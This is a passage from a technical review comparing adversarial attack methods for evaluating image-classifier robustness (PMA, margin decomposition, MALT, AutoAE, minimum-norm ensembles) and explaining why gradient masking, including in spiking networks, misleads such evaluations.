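Like the ordinary margin loss, PM is negative while the model classifies the image correctly and reaches zero at the decision boundary. Its gradient follows from the rule ∇p = p · ∇log p, which applies to each of the two terms:

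∇PM = p(m) · ∇log p(m) + p(y) · ∇(−log p(y)).

The first gradient is that of a targeted cross-entropy, which pushes the image towards class m. The second, ∇(−log p(y)), is that of the untargeted cross-entropy, which pushes the image away from its true class in any direction. A step on PM therefore combines a targeted and an untargeted attack, weighted by the model's current probabilities.

The ordinary margin loss mixes the same two gradients in fixed, equal parts, because log p(m) − log p(y) = z(m) − z(y). The losses differ in their gradients with respect to each logit, which the table shows for two invented sets of probabilities, scaled so that the true class's gradient is −1.

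| Probabilities (true, runner-up, third) | Loss | True class | Runner-up | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | Cross-entropy | −1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | PM | −1 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | Margin | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.46, 0.44, 0.10 | Cross-entropy | −1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 0.46, 0.44, 0.10 | PM | −1 | 0.996 | 0.004 |
| 0.46, 0.44, 0.10 | Margin | −1 | 1 | 0 |

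While the model is confident, PM gives the third class some weight, so the search can still turn towards it. Near the boundary, PM acts almost entirely on the two leading classes, as the margin loss does throughout.

PM should be most useful when there are many wrong classes to choose from, and the results fit this. Xie and colleagues ran plain PGD with four losses. On ten CIFAR-10 models, PM lowered robust accuracy by 0.03 to 0.75 points more than the best of the other three losses. On 11 ImageNet models, the gain was 0.59 to 1.56 points.

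Unlike DLR, PM depends on the scale of the logits, so very large logits should cause it the same numerical trouble as cross-entropy.

### Attacking one half of the margin first

PMA takes its search procedure from an earlier attack, margin decomposition (MD). *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced MD for models on which the two terms of the margin loss pull in opposite directions.

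They illustrate the problem with a toy classifier whose single input value can change by up to 2 in either direction. Increasing the input lowers the true class's logit, and decreasing it raises the wrong class's logit. At the starting point, the true class's logit changes faster, so an attack on the full margin increases the input and ends at +2, where the classifier is still correct. The adversarial example is at −2, and an attack that followed only the wrong class's logit would have found it.

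MD therefore splits each run into two stages. In the first, it either raises z(m) or lowers z(y), switching at each restart. In the second, it starts where the first stage ended and maximizes the full margin loss. Each stage begins with steps of 2ε and gradually shrinks them to zero. The first stage serves a similar purpose to A³'s initialization, but it uses two fixed directions and doesn't learn from other images.

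Ma and colleagues tested 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. On every model, MD gave a robust accuracy 0.5 to 6.4 points lower than the best of four other untargeted attacks. They also built an ensemble, MDE, that combines MD, a targeted version of MD, APGD-CE and FAB. Liu and colleagues tested A³ on four of the same models, and the two teams' AutoAttack figures agree to within 0.03 points. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

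| Defence | PGD | MD | AutoAttack | MDE | A³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05 | 45.07 | 36.46 | 36.55 | 36.21 |
| Feature scattering | 69.35 | 42.16 | 36.65 | 36.25 | 36.31 |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 60.61 | 39.91 | 34.19 | 33.84 | 34.00 |
| Max-margin adversarial training | 47.96 | 43.82 | 41.51 | 41.34 | 41.27 |

MD corrected most of PGD's error on the first three models, but its figures were still 5.5 to 8.6 points above AutoAttack's, so a good single attack was not enough there. A³ and MDE had similar results, each doing better on two of the four models.

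### How close one attack gets

PMA is MD with probabilities in place of logits. Xie and colleagues ran it for 100 steps per image, 25 of them in the first stage, with a single restart. With one restart, the attack never switches between the two halves of the loss. If restart numbering starts at one, as in the printed algorithm, the first stage only lowers p(y). That gradient has the same sign as the cross-entropy gradient, so PMA would amount to 25 steps of PGD on cross-entropy followed by 75 steps on PM. Two restarts of 50 steps would use both halves, but gave slightly worse results on all six models that Xie and colleagues tried.

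Their main test covered 29 models from the top of the RobustBench rankings: ten for CIFAR-10, eight for CIFAR-100 and 11 for ImageNet. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for five of them. The "PMA + targeted" column gives the results when AutoAttack's targeted APGD is added, which makes nine more runs of 100 steps.

| Model | PGD, margin loss | PGD, PM loss | MD | PMA | AutoAttack | PMA + targeted |
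|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked CIFAR-10 model | 71.94 | 71.76 | 71.14 | 71.10 | 71.10 | 71.05 |
| Mixture of two networks, CIFAR-10 | 69.52 | 69.49 | 68.59 | 68.43 | 68.06 | 67.91 |
| Large convolutional network, CIFAR-100 | 38.93 | 38.05 | 37.31 | 37.20 | 36.89 | 36.85 |
| Swin-L (a vision transformer), ImageNet | 59.31 | 57.97 | 57.42 | 57.35 | 57.26 | 57.20 |
| ConvNeXt-L with a convolutional stem, ImageNet | 57.88 | 56.50 | 56.49 | 55.94 | 55.86 | 55.81 |

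Most of PMA's advantage over PGD comes from the two-stage procedure. On the first model, changing only the loss lowered accuracy by 0.18 points, while changing only the procedure lowered it by 0.80. Once the procedure is in place, the new loss adds little. PMA improved on MD by a median of 0.09 points across the 29 models, although the gain reached 0.55 on the ConvNeXt-L model.

AutoAttack was still stronger than PMA on 26 of the 29 models. They tied on one, and PMA was stronger on two, by 0.03 points each. The paper's text lists three wins for PMA, but its table shows two and a tie. On average, accuracy under PMA was 0.12 points higher than under AutoAttack, or 12 images in 10,000. The largest gap, 0.37 points, was on the mixture of two networks.

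PMA's speed makes up for a gap of this size in many uses. Xie and colleagues timed both attacks on one ImageNet model, and PMA took 718 seconds, about 3% of AutoAttack's 22,328. The time saved should be smaller on weak models, because AutoAttack finishes quickly when most images break early, whereas PMA as printed takes all 100 steps on every image.

Adding targeted APGD to PMA made it stronger than AutoAttack on all 29 models. The pair's robust accuracy figures were 0.02 to 0.15 points lower, and it took about 25% of AutoAttack's time. PMA pushes an image towards whichever wrong class currently scores highest, so it may miss images that can only be misclassified as another class. The nine targeted runs catch many of these. Adding more attacks, up to 17 in all, lowered measured robust accuracy further.

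### Choosing the target class

AutoAttack aims at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, but ImageNet has 999 wrong classes. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, choose the nine by an estimate of distance instead. Their method, MALT, takes the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, computes for each class j

score(j) = (z(y) − z(j)) / ‖∇z(y) − ∇z(j)‖,

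and runs targeted APGD towards the nine with the lowest scores.

The numerator is the gap the attack has to close, and the denominator is how fast the gap closes as the image moves. A class with a gap of 2 and a closing speed of 1 is two units away, while a class with a gap of 3 and a speed of 3 is one unit away, even though its logit is lower. Melamed and colleagues prove that if a classifier's logits are linear functions of the image, the class with the lowest score gives the smallest adversarial change in ℓ2. Real networks aren't linear, but the researchers found that the gradients of defended models change little over short random moves and somewhat more over adversarial ones.

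MALT needs 1,900 passes on an image it fails to break, including 100 to compute the scores, against 9,727 for AutoAttack by the MALT paper's count. Of the nine models tested under ℓ∞, MALT was stronger than AutoAttack on eight, by at most 0.07 points, and equal on one. It ran about five times faster on ImageNet and 3.5 times faster on CIFAR-100. For two of the ImageNet images that only MALT broke, the successful target classes ranked 18th and 52nd by logit, so AutoAttack never targeted them.

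CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes, so MALT could change only the order in which it targeted them. Its formula also may not be the best one for these ℓ∞ tests, because the same linear reasoning would divide the gap by the sum of the absolute gradient differences under ℓ∞, not by their ℓ2 norm.

### Moving in more varied directions

An attack can also find other target classes as it runs if its steps are varied enough. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (Yamamura, Sato and colleagues, 2022) compared APGD with Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG), the first conjugate gradient attack and the predecessor of ReACG. Each attack had five restarts of 100 steps on 64 RobustBench models. For 63 of the models, ACG succeeded on more images than APGD. On about three quarters of the models, one restart of ACG did at least as well as five of APGD.

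ACG multiplies the previous search direction s by

β = −⟨g(k), g(k) − g(k−1)⟩ / ⟨s(k−1), g(k) − g(k−1)⟩

before adding it to the new gradient g(k). Here ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. ACG's successive points were further apart than APGD's. After an APGD step, clipping back into the ball tended to return the point close to where it had been.

On CIFAR-10 models, the leading wrong class changed at least once during the attack for 42% of images under ACG and for 1.4% under APGD. Among the images that only ACG broke, 96% ended with a different leading wrong class from the one APGD had pushed them towards. This is good evidence that APGD fails on these images because it keeps pushing them towards an unsuitable class.

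The variety matters mainly at the start. On the max-margin model, ACG broke 55.77% of the images and APGD 49.67% (both figures include images that the model already got wrong). An attack that began with conjugate gradients and switched to ordinary ones once the steps shrank did as well as ACG. The opposite order lost nearly all of ACG's advantage over APGD. Even so, ACG left this model with 44.23% accuracy, about three points more than A³ did.

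PMA appears to be stronger than either conjugate gradient attack. Yamamura and colleagues' 2024 test of ReACG and Xie and colleagues' test of PMA have 18 CIFAR models in common. On every one, PMA gave a lower robust accuracy than ReACG with the DLR loss, by 0.3 to 1.3 points. The two teams' APGD results on these models nearly agree, so the comparison looks fair.

### Buying the most success per step

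The second route keeps several attacks but decides before the test how much computation each one gets. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, did this with a tool called AutoAE. (They are a different team from the one that built A³.) AutoAE starts with an empty ensemble and a pool of attacks. It then repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps with the largest

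(additional share of images broken) / (additional steps),

until nothing in the pool breaks any more images or the budget runs out.

Each addition tends to help less than the one before, because breaking an image that an earlier attack already broke doesn't raise the success rate. These diminishing returns guarantee that the rule's success rate is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best that any ensemble from the pool could achieve with the same number of steps. The guarantee is loose, since AutoAE's ensemble might break only 32% of the images when the best ensemble breaks half. It also holds only for the model and images used to build the ensemble.

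The practical results are better than that. Liu, Peng and Tang built one ensemble for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, each on a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, and ran them unchanged on 45 leading defences. These ensembles did at least as well as existing ones on 44 of the defences, and on 29 they gave the lowest robust accuracy known at the time.

### Planning for every perturbation size

AutoAE produces a plan for one value of ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, plan for all values at once, partly because the ranking of defences can change with ε. They use minimum-norm attacks, such as FAB in AutoAttack, which look for the smallest change to an input that makes the model err.

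Scionis and colleagues also turned APGD into a minimum-norm attack, which searches inside a ball whose radius changes during the run. When the attack finds an adversarial example, the radius shrinks towards the size of the smallest successful change so far. Otherwise it grows. For each image, the attack returns a distance that is equal to or larger than the true minimum.

These distances give the model's accuracy at every perturbation size ε. The accuracy at ε is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and whose distance is greater than ε. AutoAttack needs a separate test for each ε to measure these accuracies.

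Running every attack in the pool at full length and keeping the smallest distance for each image gives the lowest curve the pool can produce. Scionis and colleagues call this the attack frontier. They score an attack or ensemble by how close it comes to the frontier, using the Attack Optimality Index (AOI):

AOI = (ρ(0) · ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − area under the frontier).

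Here ρ(0) is the clean accuracy and ε₀ is the size at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy. An attack scores 0 if it finds nothing up to ε₀ and 1 if it matches the frontier. The frontier depends on which attacks are in the pool, so an attack can score 1 without finding the true smallest changes.

Their planning rule resembles AutoAE's. At each step it considers giving some attack more queries, where a query is one forward or backward pass, and picks the option with the largest

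(AOI after − AOI before) / (queries added).

In this invented example, a model classifies four images correctly, and the smallest changes in the frontier are 2, 4, 6 and 8, in units of 1/255. So far the ensemble contains only attack A, with 400 queries. Each row shows the smallest change the ensemble would have found for each image.

| Option | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | AOI | Queries added | Gain per 100 queries |
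|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A at 400 queries | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 0.75 | – | – |
| Raise A to 800 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 0.83 | 400 | 0.021 |
| Add B with 200 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 0.83 | 200 | 0.042 |
| Add B with 1,000 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 0.025 |

The area under a curve is the average distance, with anything above ε₀ = 8 counted as 8. This is (3 + 4 + 8 + 8)/4 = 5.75 for the first row and 5 for the frontier, so the AOI is (8 − 5.75)/(8 − 5) = 0.75. Adding B with 1,000 queries would reach the frontier in one step, but the rule picks B with 200 queries because that gives the largest gain per query. The rule can still lengthen B's run later.

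### What the planned ensembles achieved

Scionis and colleagues applied the rule to 17 defended CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, using their average AOI. They recorded the ensemble at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image and tested all three versions on 13 other models. The average AOI on the new models stayed within 0.4 percentage points of that on the first 17, so the plan carries over well to similar defences.

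The table shows results for the 13 new models. The last three columns refer to the ensembles with 12,000 queries, and "usual size" means the ε at which evaluators normally run AutoAttack.

| Distance | Average AOI, 4,000 → 12,000 queries | At least as good as AutoAttack by AOI | At least as good at the usual size | Average gain at the usual size (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 (sum of absolute changes) | 97.83% → 98.94% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 |
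| ℓ2 | 98.83% → 99.56% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.29% → 99.57% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | −0.2 |

The planned ensemble was clearly stronger under ℓ2. On one ImageNet model, it reduced accuracy to 15.5% at the usual perturbation size, while AutoAttack only reduced it to 20.3%. Each test used 1,000 images, so the model still classified 48 more images correctly under AutoAttack. That model was trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, and AutoAttack's largest misses under ℓ2 were all on ImageNet models of this kind.

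Under ℓ∞, the most common norm for comparing defences, the ensemble did better by AOI on most models but worse at the usual perturbation size on eight of 13. On five of those eight, it trailed by only one or two images, and the largest gap was nine.

The comparison by AOI also slightly favours the planned ensembles. AutoAttack doesn't produce a curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten perturbation sizes and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. This could explain those differences under ℓ∞ that are only a few hundredths of a point, but the differences under ℓ2 are too large for that.

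The ℓ∞ plan spends 8,700 of its 12,000 queries on restarts from random points and only 100 on runs aimed at a target class, whereas AutoAttack, MALT and the PMA pair all rely on targeted runs. The ℓ2 plan spends 4,700 queries on targeted runs. Every attack in the pool needs gradients, so the planned ensembles have no equivalent of Square Attack. Scionis and colleagues warn that these ensembles don't faithfully evaluate defences with masked gradients.

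An evaluator can extend a planned test without starting again, because each ensemble contains the smaller ones. Scionis and colleagues suggest using this to reject weak candidates early. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, the evaluator can stop, because further queries can only lower the new curve. This comparison shows which defence looks better under this ensemble, but not which is more robust, since a stronger attack might lower the established defence's curve as well.

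### What each method adapts, and to what

A³ is the only one of these methods that uses results on some images to decide how to attack others.

| Method | What it adapts | When | To which model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A³ | Starting directions, and which images to keep attacking | During the test, between restarts | The model being tested |
| PMA | The mix of targeted and untargeted gradients | At every step, separately for each image | The model being tested |
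| MALT | The nine target classes | Once per image, before its attack | The model being tested |
| AutoAE | The attacks and their numbers of steps | Before the test | One reference model for each distance |
| Planned minimum-norm ensembles | The number of queries for each attack | Before the test | 17 reference models |

This affects how each method can fail. A planned ensemble has the wrong proportions if the new model differs greatly from the reference models, and it cannot detect the mismatch. A³ can adapt to an unusual model, but only if its first restart breaks enough images to learn from. PMA needs neither reference models nor early successes, but it searches each image only once.

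The methods also use their computation for different purposes. On the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Liu and colleagues' comparison, A³ made about 670 passes per test image, while the largest planned ensemble makes 12,000. A³ therefore needs much less computation to test a single perturbation size, ε. But it would need another test for each additional ε, so measuring accuracy at about 18 sizes would take roughly the same computation with either method.

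### Comparisons at similar cost

None of the three main papers compares A³, PMA and planned ensembles using the same amount of computation. Liu and colleagues published A³ before the other two existed. Scionis and colleagues describe A³ and AutoAE as related work but did not run either.

Xie and colleagues also included ACG in their 100-step test, which was too short for most of A³'s restarts. ACG beat the shortened A³ on five of the six usable models but was weaker than PMA on all six. On five of the models, ACG's results were 0.2 to 0.3 points worse than those Yamamura and colleagues reported, so the test may not show PMA's rivals at full strength. That difference is too small to erase PMA's lead over ACG, which was at least 0.9 points.

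One CIFAR-100 network allows a rough comparison of the attacks at full length. It appears in the tests of PMA and MALT, and almost certainly in those of A³ and Constraint Relaxation (CR), an attack by Pan and colleagues that is allowed to leave the ball temporarily. AutoAttack's result is 36.88% or 36.89% in all four. The pass counts marked "about" are estimates based on each attack's settings and the number of surviving images.

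| Attack | Robust accuracy | Backward passes per test image |
|---|---|---|
| PMA | 37.20% | about 70 |
| AutoAttack | 36.88% | about 730 |
| CR | 36.87% | 54 |
| A³ | 36.86% | 125 |
| PMA + targeted APGD | 36.85% | about 400 |
| MALT | 36.81% | about 430 |

PMA missed 34 images that A³ broke, but used about 55 fewer backward passes per image. Each of the two attacks with nine targeted runs broke slightly more images than A³ but took more than three times as many backward passes. Results from a single model are weak evidence, but on this one CR balances images broken against backward passes better than A³, which does better than the targeted attacks.

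Some of these ideas could be combined. The targeted attack paired with PMA spends nearly all its computation on images that never break, and A³'s discarding rule reduces this kind of waste. A³ could also maximize the PM loss instead of its usual loss, and the results for plain PGD suggest that the gain would be largest on ImageNet.

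## Why do strong attacks fail on models that hide their gradients?

Nearly all strong attacks use the gradient to choose each step, so they fail when the gradient is zero or points in an unhelpful direction. Switching from PGD to A³ lowers the measured robust accuracy by about one percentage point on an ordinary adversarially trained model, but can lower it by more than 50 points on a model that masks its gradients.

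The table shows six of the CIFAR-10 models that Liu and colleagues tested. TRADES is the ordinary one. Figures are percentages, and "reported" is the robust accuracy given in the defence's own paper.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Reported | PGD | ODI | AutoAttack | A³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.92 | 56.43 | 54.02 | 53.31 | 53.08 | 53.01 |
| Level-set control | 81.30 | 79.67 | 40.26 | 40.23 | 40.22 | 39.83 |
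| Feature scattering | 89.98 | 60.60 | 54.63 | 42.91 | 36.62 | 36.31 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25 | 68.70 | 66.72 | 49.35 | 36.45 | 36.21 |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 91.51 | 57.23 | 56.04 | 43.15 | 34.22 | 34.00 |
| Manifold regularisation | 90.84 | 77.68 | 52.77 | 19.73 | 1.35 | 0.89 |

An evaluator who stopped at PGD would have judged manifold regularisation about as robust as TRADES, although it has almost no robustness.

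The big drop in accuracy comes at different stages for different models. For level-set control, which shapes the surfaces on which the network's output is constant, it comes between the reported figure and PGD. For adversarial interpolation, PGD brings accuracy barely below the reported figure, ODI lowers it by another 17 percentage points, and AutoAttack by a further 13. PGD and ODI used the same loss, step sizes and number of attack steps in these tests, so the 17-point drop comes from their different starting points. For manifold regularisation, the starting points account for a 33-point drop.

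### Gradients that round to zero

Level-set control has the simplest problem. If p(i) is the probability that the model gives to class i, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇CE = (p(y) − 1) · ∇z(y) + Σ p(i) · ∇z(i), summing over the wrong classes i.

When the model is very confident, p(y) is close to 1 and every other p(i) is close to 0, so all the weights in this formula shrink. The table shows this for a two-class model, using the 32-bit arithmetic that is standard for neural networks. The lead is the true class's logit minus the other class's.

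| Lead of the true class | Weight on ∇z(y) | Weight on the wrong class's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| 10 | −0.000045 | 0.000045 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.000000002 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 |

Shrinking gradients harm PGD under ℓ∞ only because of rounding. PGD uses only the gradient's signs, which are the same at a lead of 10 as at a lead of 2, although the gradient is over 2,000 times smaller. Just below 1, 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000006 apart, so beyond a lead of about 17 the computer stores p(y) as exactly 1 and the true class's term in the gradient becomes zero. Beyond a lead of about 104, the wrong class's term becomes zero too. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD then stays where it is.

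Croce and Hein showed this on the level-set model by running 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, first with the original logits and then with all logits divided by 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack had little effect. Rescaling the logits was enough to get a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

The margin loss avoids the problem because its weights are always 1 and −1, however confident the model is. Liu and colleagues used the margin loss for all their attacks, which probably explains why even plain PGD came within 0.04 points of AutoAttack on this model.

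### A loss that points the wrong way

Models trained with adversarial interpolation, feature scattering or sensible adversarial learning have the imbalanced gradients that Ma and colleagues identified, in which one term of the margin loss dominates the other. Following the gradient of this loss leads away from many of the adversarial examples, even though the gradient is nonzero and has no serious rounding error.

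Suppose an image has only four colour values, with these gradients:

| Colour value | Wrong class's logit | Minus the true class's logit | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | −4 | −3 |
| Second | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Fourth | 1 | 2 | 3 |

PGD follows the signs in the last column. If the logits were linear, a step of size 1 would lower the true class's logit by 8 and raise the wrong class's by 1, so the margin loss would rise by 9. A step based on the wrong class's logit alone would raise that logit by 5, but it would also raise the true class's by 6, so the margin loss would fall by 1.

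PGD's choice is the best one for a single step, but it goes wrong if the true class's logit soon stops falling while the wrong class's logit would have kept rising in the other direction. An attack that always increases the margin loss misses the better direction, because moving that way lowers the margin loss at first.

Ma and colleagues measure the imbalance on the colour values where the two terms push in opposite directions, which in this example are the first three. The true class's term is larger on the first two, where the margin gradient has a total size of 5, and the wrong class's term is larger on the third, where it has a size of 1. The gradient imbalance ratio is therefore 5. A high ratio is only a hint, because it describes the starting point and can change during the attack. One defence had a higher ratio than sensible adversarial learning but was 11 points more robust.

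A more direct test is to attack one term of the loss at a time. On four models with high imbalance, including the three above, 20 steps of PGD on the wrong class's logit alone broke more images than 20 steps on the full margin. On a model with standard adversarial training, dropping one of the two terms weakened the attack, as expected.

One cause is label smoothing, which trains a model on labels that give every wrong class the same small probability. This encourages equal logits for the wrong classes, so their gradients become small and the true class's term dominates. Ma and colleagues trained the same network with and without label smoothing and compared its robust accuracy, in per cent, under PGD and margin decomposition (MD).

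| Training | PGD | MD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary training with label smoothing | 10.86 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial training | 45.32 | 44.70 |
| Adversarial training with label smoothing | 51.15 | 44.54 |

Judged by PGD, label smoothing improved the adversarially trained model by nearly six points. Under MD it made no real difference.

More computation hardly helps an attack overcome imbalanced gradients. On the adversarial interpolation model, PGD with 40 steps left a robust accuracy of 72.48%, and 100 restarts of 400 steps each, tested on 1,000 images, left 70.70%. MD lowered it to 45.07% with runs of 100 steps. The model also passed the usual checks for gradient masking.

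Avoiding gradients doesn't help either. Ma and colleagues tried SPSA, which estimates a direction by comparing the loss at random nearby points. It fooled the interpolation model on 24.8% of images, slightly fewer than PGD, because it was maximizing the same misleading loss. With MD's losses, its success rate rose to 40.3%. Against a model trained with bilateral adversarial training, which also uses label smoothing, SPSA succeeded on 36.00% of images and PGD on 39.05%.

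An attack's objective can also be wrong from the start. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) reports that a defence that adds dummy classes to absorb attacks had 56.80% robust accuracy under AutoAttack but 26.42% under a tailored attack.

### Starts that first raise the true class

Imbalanced gradients may explain the odd starting directions that Liu and colleagues found. Against the feature scattering and adversarial interpolation defenses, successful runs tended to start by raising the logits of both the true class and the wrong class. In the four-value example, the step chosen to raise the wrong class's logit also raises the true class's.

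Ma and colleagues also saw this on the interpolation model. The margin loss stayed flat when they moved an image in the direction that lowers the true class's logit, but it rose steeply in the opposite direction, so an attack could succeed by *raising* that logit. ADI pushes its starting points in that direction because, on this model, it learns to give the true class a positive weight.

Liu and colleagues call gradient masking only "a potential reason" for these directions. They did not test it separately, and their main evidence is that weak attacks do badly on these models while strong ones do well. For adversarial interpolation, measurements by Ma and colleagues make this explanation quite convincing.

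The imbalance explanation is less well supported for manifold regularisation. Successful starts there raised the true class's logit and lowered the wrong class's, which the explanation does not predict. The model clearly misleads PGD, but nobody has shown why starting in the wrong direction helps.

### Rough loss surfaces

A gradient describes the loss only very close to a point. If the loss surface is covered in small ripples, the gradient gives the slope of the ripple at that point, not the general slope.

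Take a single colour value that may change by δ, in units of 1/255, up to 8 in either direction. Suppose the margin loss is

L(δ) = −1 + 0.2δ + 0.5 sin(2πδ).

The loss rises by 0.2 per unit of δ on average, and adversarial examples exist a little beyond δ = 3. But an attack that starts at δ = 0 and takes small steps climbs the first ripple and stops at about δ = 0.26, where the loss is −0.45. The slope is 3.34 at δ = 0 and −2.94 at δ = 0.5, so attacks that start very close together can move in opposite directions.

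There are several ways to recover the general slope:

- Comparing the loss at δ = 0 and δ = 1 gives exactly 0.2. Gradient-free attacks make comparisons of this kind, which is why they can succeed on a rough surface.
- Averaging the slopes at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 also gives 0.2.
- Long steps can jump over the ripples. Croce and Hein found that fixed-step PGD beat APGD mainly on models where the largest step they tried, 2ε, worked best, and they attribute this to gradient masking.

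In *MUTEN*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2021) made several copies of a network, slightly altered the weights or neurons of each, and attacked the copies and the original together using the average of their gradients. This increased the success rates of four standard attacks by up to 45 percentage points, but it did not always help when the permitted change to the input was very small.

A³ is partly protected against ripples because its initialization steps have length ε, its attack steps start at that size, and its restarts begin from varied points. But every direction it follows is still a gradient at a single point.

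### Steps without a derivative

Some defences contain a step that has no useful derivative. If a defence rounds each colour value to the nearest tenth, then 0.52 and 0.54 both become 0.5, while 0.56 becomes 0.6. The derivative is zero at all three values, so PGD has no gradient to follow, even though moving from 0.52 to 0.56 changes the output.

The k-winners-take-all defence puts such jumps inside the network. Each layer keeps only its largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a layer keeps only the larger of two activations, 3.0 and 2.9. Its output is (3.0, 0), and the gradient contains no information about the second activation. If a small change to the image raises the second activation to 3.1, the output jumps to (0, 3.1), and everything the later layers compute may change.

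M4, the fourth model in the study by Melis and colleagues, hides its gradients. APGD-CE fooled it on 64.3% of 1,000 images, and adding targeted APGD raised this to 75.6%. FAB added nothing. Square Attack then raised the success rate to 86.5% by fooling the model on 109 of the 244 images that had survived all the gradient attacks. This gain was about the same with random starting noise or EoT. On each of the study's three ordinary models, FAB and Square Attack together broke at most two additional images.

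An ensemble without Square Attack would have reported a robust accuracy of 24.4% on M4 instead of 13.5%. The gradient attacks still broke most of the images. Masking is often partial, so a low robust accuracy from gradient attacks can still be well above the true one.

### Spiking networks

Spiking neural networks have this problem in every layer. Their neurons imitate biological ones, sending a spike (a 1) when an internal value called the potential exceeds a threshold and otherwise sending 0. The derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it doesn't exist. Researchers therefore train these networks with a surrogate gradient, which replaces the derivative with that of a smooth curve. A common choice is

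slope = α / (2 · [1 + (παx/2)²]),

where x is the distance from the threshold and α sets how sharp the curve is. With α = 2, the slope is 1 at the threshold and 0.09 at a distance of 1. With α = 10, the two slopes are 5 and 0.02. A sharp curve is closer to the real step, but it almost ignores neurons that are far from firing.

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let the attack adjust the sharpness, α, during the search, separately for each neuron, time step and image. The further a neuron has recently been from its threshold, the lower its α. They also changed the attack's step rule. The table gives success rates in per cent on two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. The usual neuron gradually loses its charge and resets after a spike, whereas a parallel spiking neuron has no fixed threshold or reset.

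| Neuron | APGD, training surrogate | APGD, adjusted surrogate | New step rule, adjusted surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual type | 75.38 | 84.06 | 88.44 |
| Parallel spiking neuron | 78.49 | 97.25 | 98.56 |

AutoAttack's APGD failed on more than a fifth of the images for the second network when it used the surrogate from training. Using the better gradient and step rule together reduced failures to less than 2% of the images.

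The loss surfaces are also rough. Even with the adjusted surrogate, PGD and APGD had not fully converged after hundreds of steps, and success rates were still rising slowly after 1,000. Attacks with the training surrogate reached a higher loss at first, but those with the adjusted surrogate later overtook them. Wang and colleagues suggest that earlier studies ranked some of these methods differently because they stopped the attacks after ten steps.

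*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) also warns that attacking with the surrogate gradient used in training can make a spiking network seem more robust than it is, and tries several surrogates in turn until one succeeds. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) describes another source of misleading gradients, in networks that send their training signals back through random matrices. Attacks that reuse those signals can be ineffective.

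*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) found that some undefended spiking networks resisted attacks about as well as several leading defences. It attributed this to their sparse gradients, in which most entries are zero, and checked the size of the gradients to rule out masking. That check is weak evidence against masking because the gradients came from a surrogate, and a surrogate with many zeros could weaken the attack without making the network any more robust. Wang and colleagues attacked related networks, but those were adversarially trained, so the results don't show whether the undefended networks are robust.

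### A smooth front end that stops gradient attacks

A model can mask its gradients even if every step has a derivative. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier. They trained only this front end, using adversarial examples, a tiny learning rate and at most one pass through the data. The front end has a shortcut that carries the image past its layers, and after training its output was almost identical to the input image.

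They also tested randomised ensembles, which pick one of three such models at random for every query. The table shows the percentage accuracy of ResNet-18 on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with sampling errors of up to six points. The last column gives accuracy under an attack that computes gradients as if the front end weren't there.

| Model | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | PGD ignoring the front end |
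|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, no front end | 91 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Single, with front end | 91 | 88 | 1 | 0 |
| Random choice of three, no front ends | 92 | 2 | 76 | – |
| Random choice of three, with front ends | 91 | 89 | 74 | 3 |

The front end stops PGD but not Square Attack. Adding the random choice, which does not stop PGD by itself, stops Square Attack too, probably because Square Attack compares scores from one query to the next, and those scores now depend on which model is chosen. Both attacks then fail, although the model has almost no real robustness.

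The most extreme result came from classifiers that had first been adversarially trained with a small radius of 2/255. The attacks used a radius of 8/255. Each row below the first gives the percentage accuracy after the named attacks, again on 500 images.

| Attacks | Single model | Random choice of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2 | 94.4 |
| Gradient attacks from AutoAttack | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| The same, then Square Attack | 41.0 | 90.8 |
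| Transfer from the classifier without its front end | 15.2 | 18.2 |

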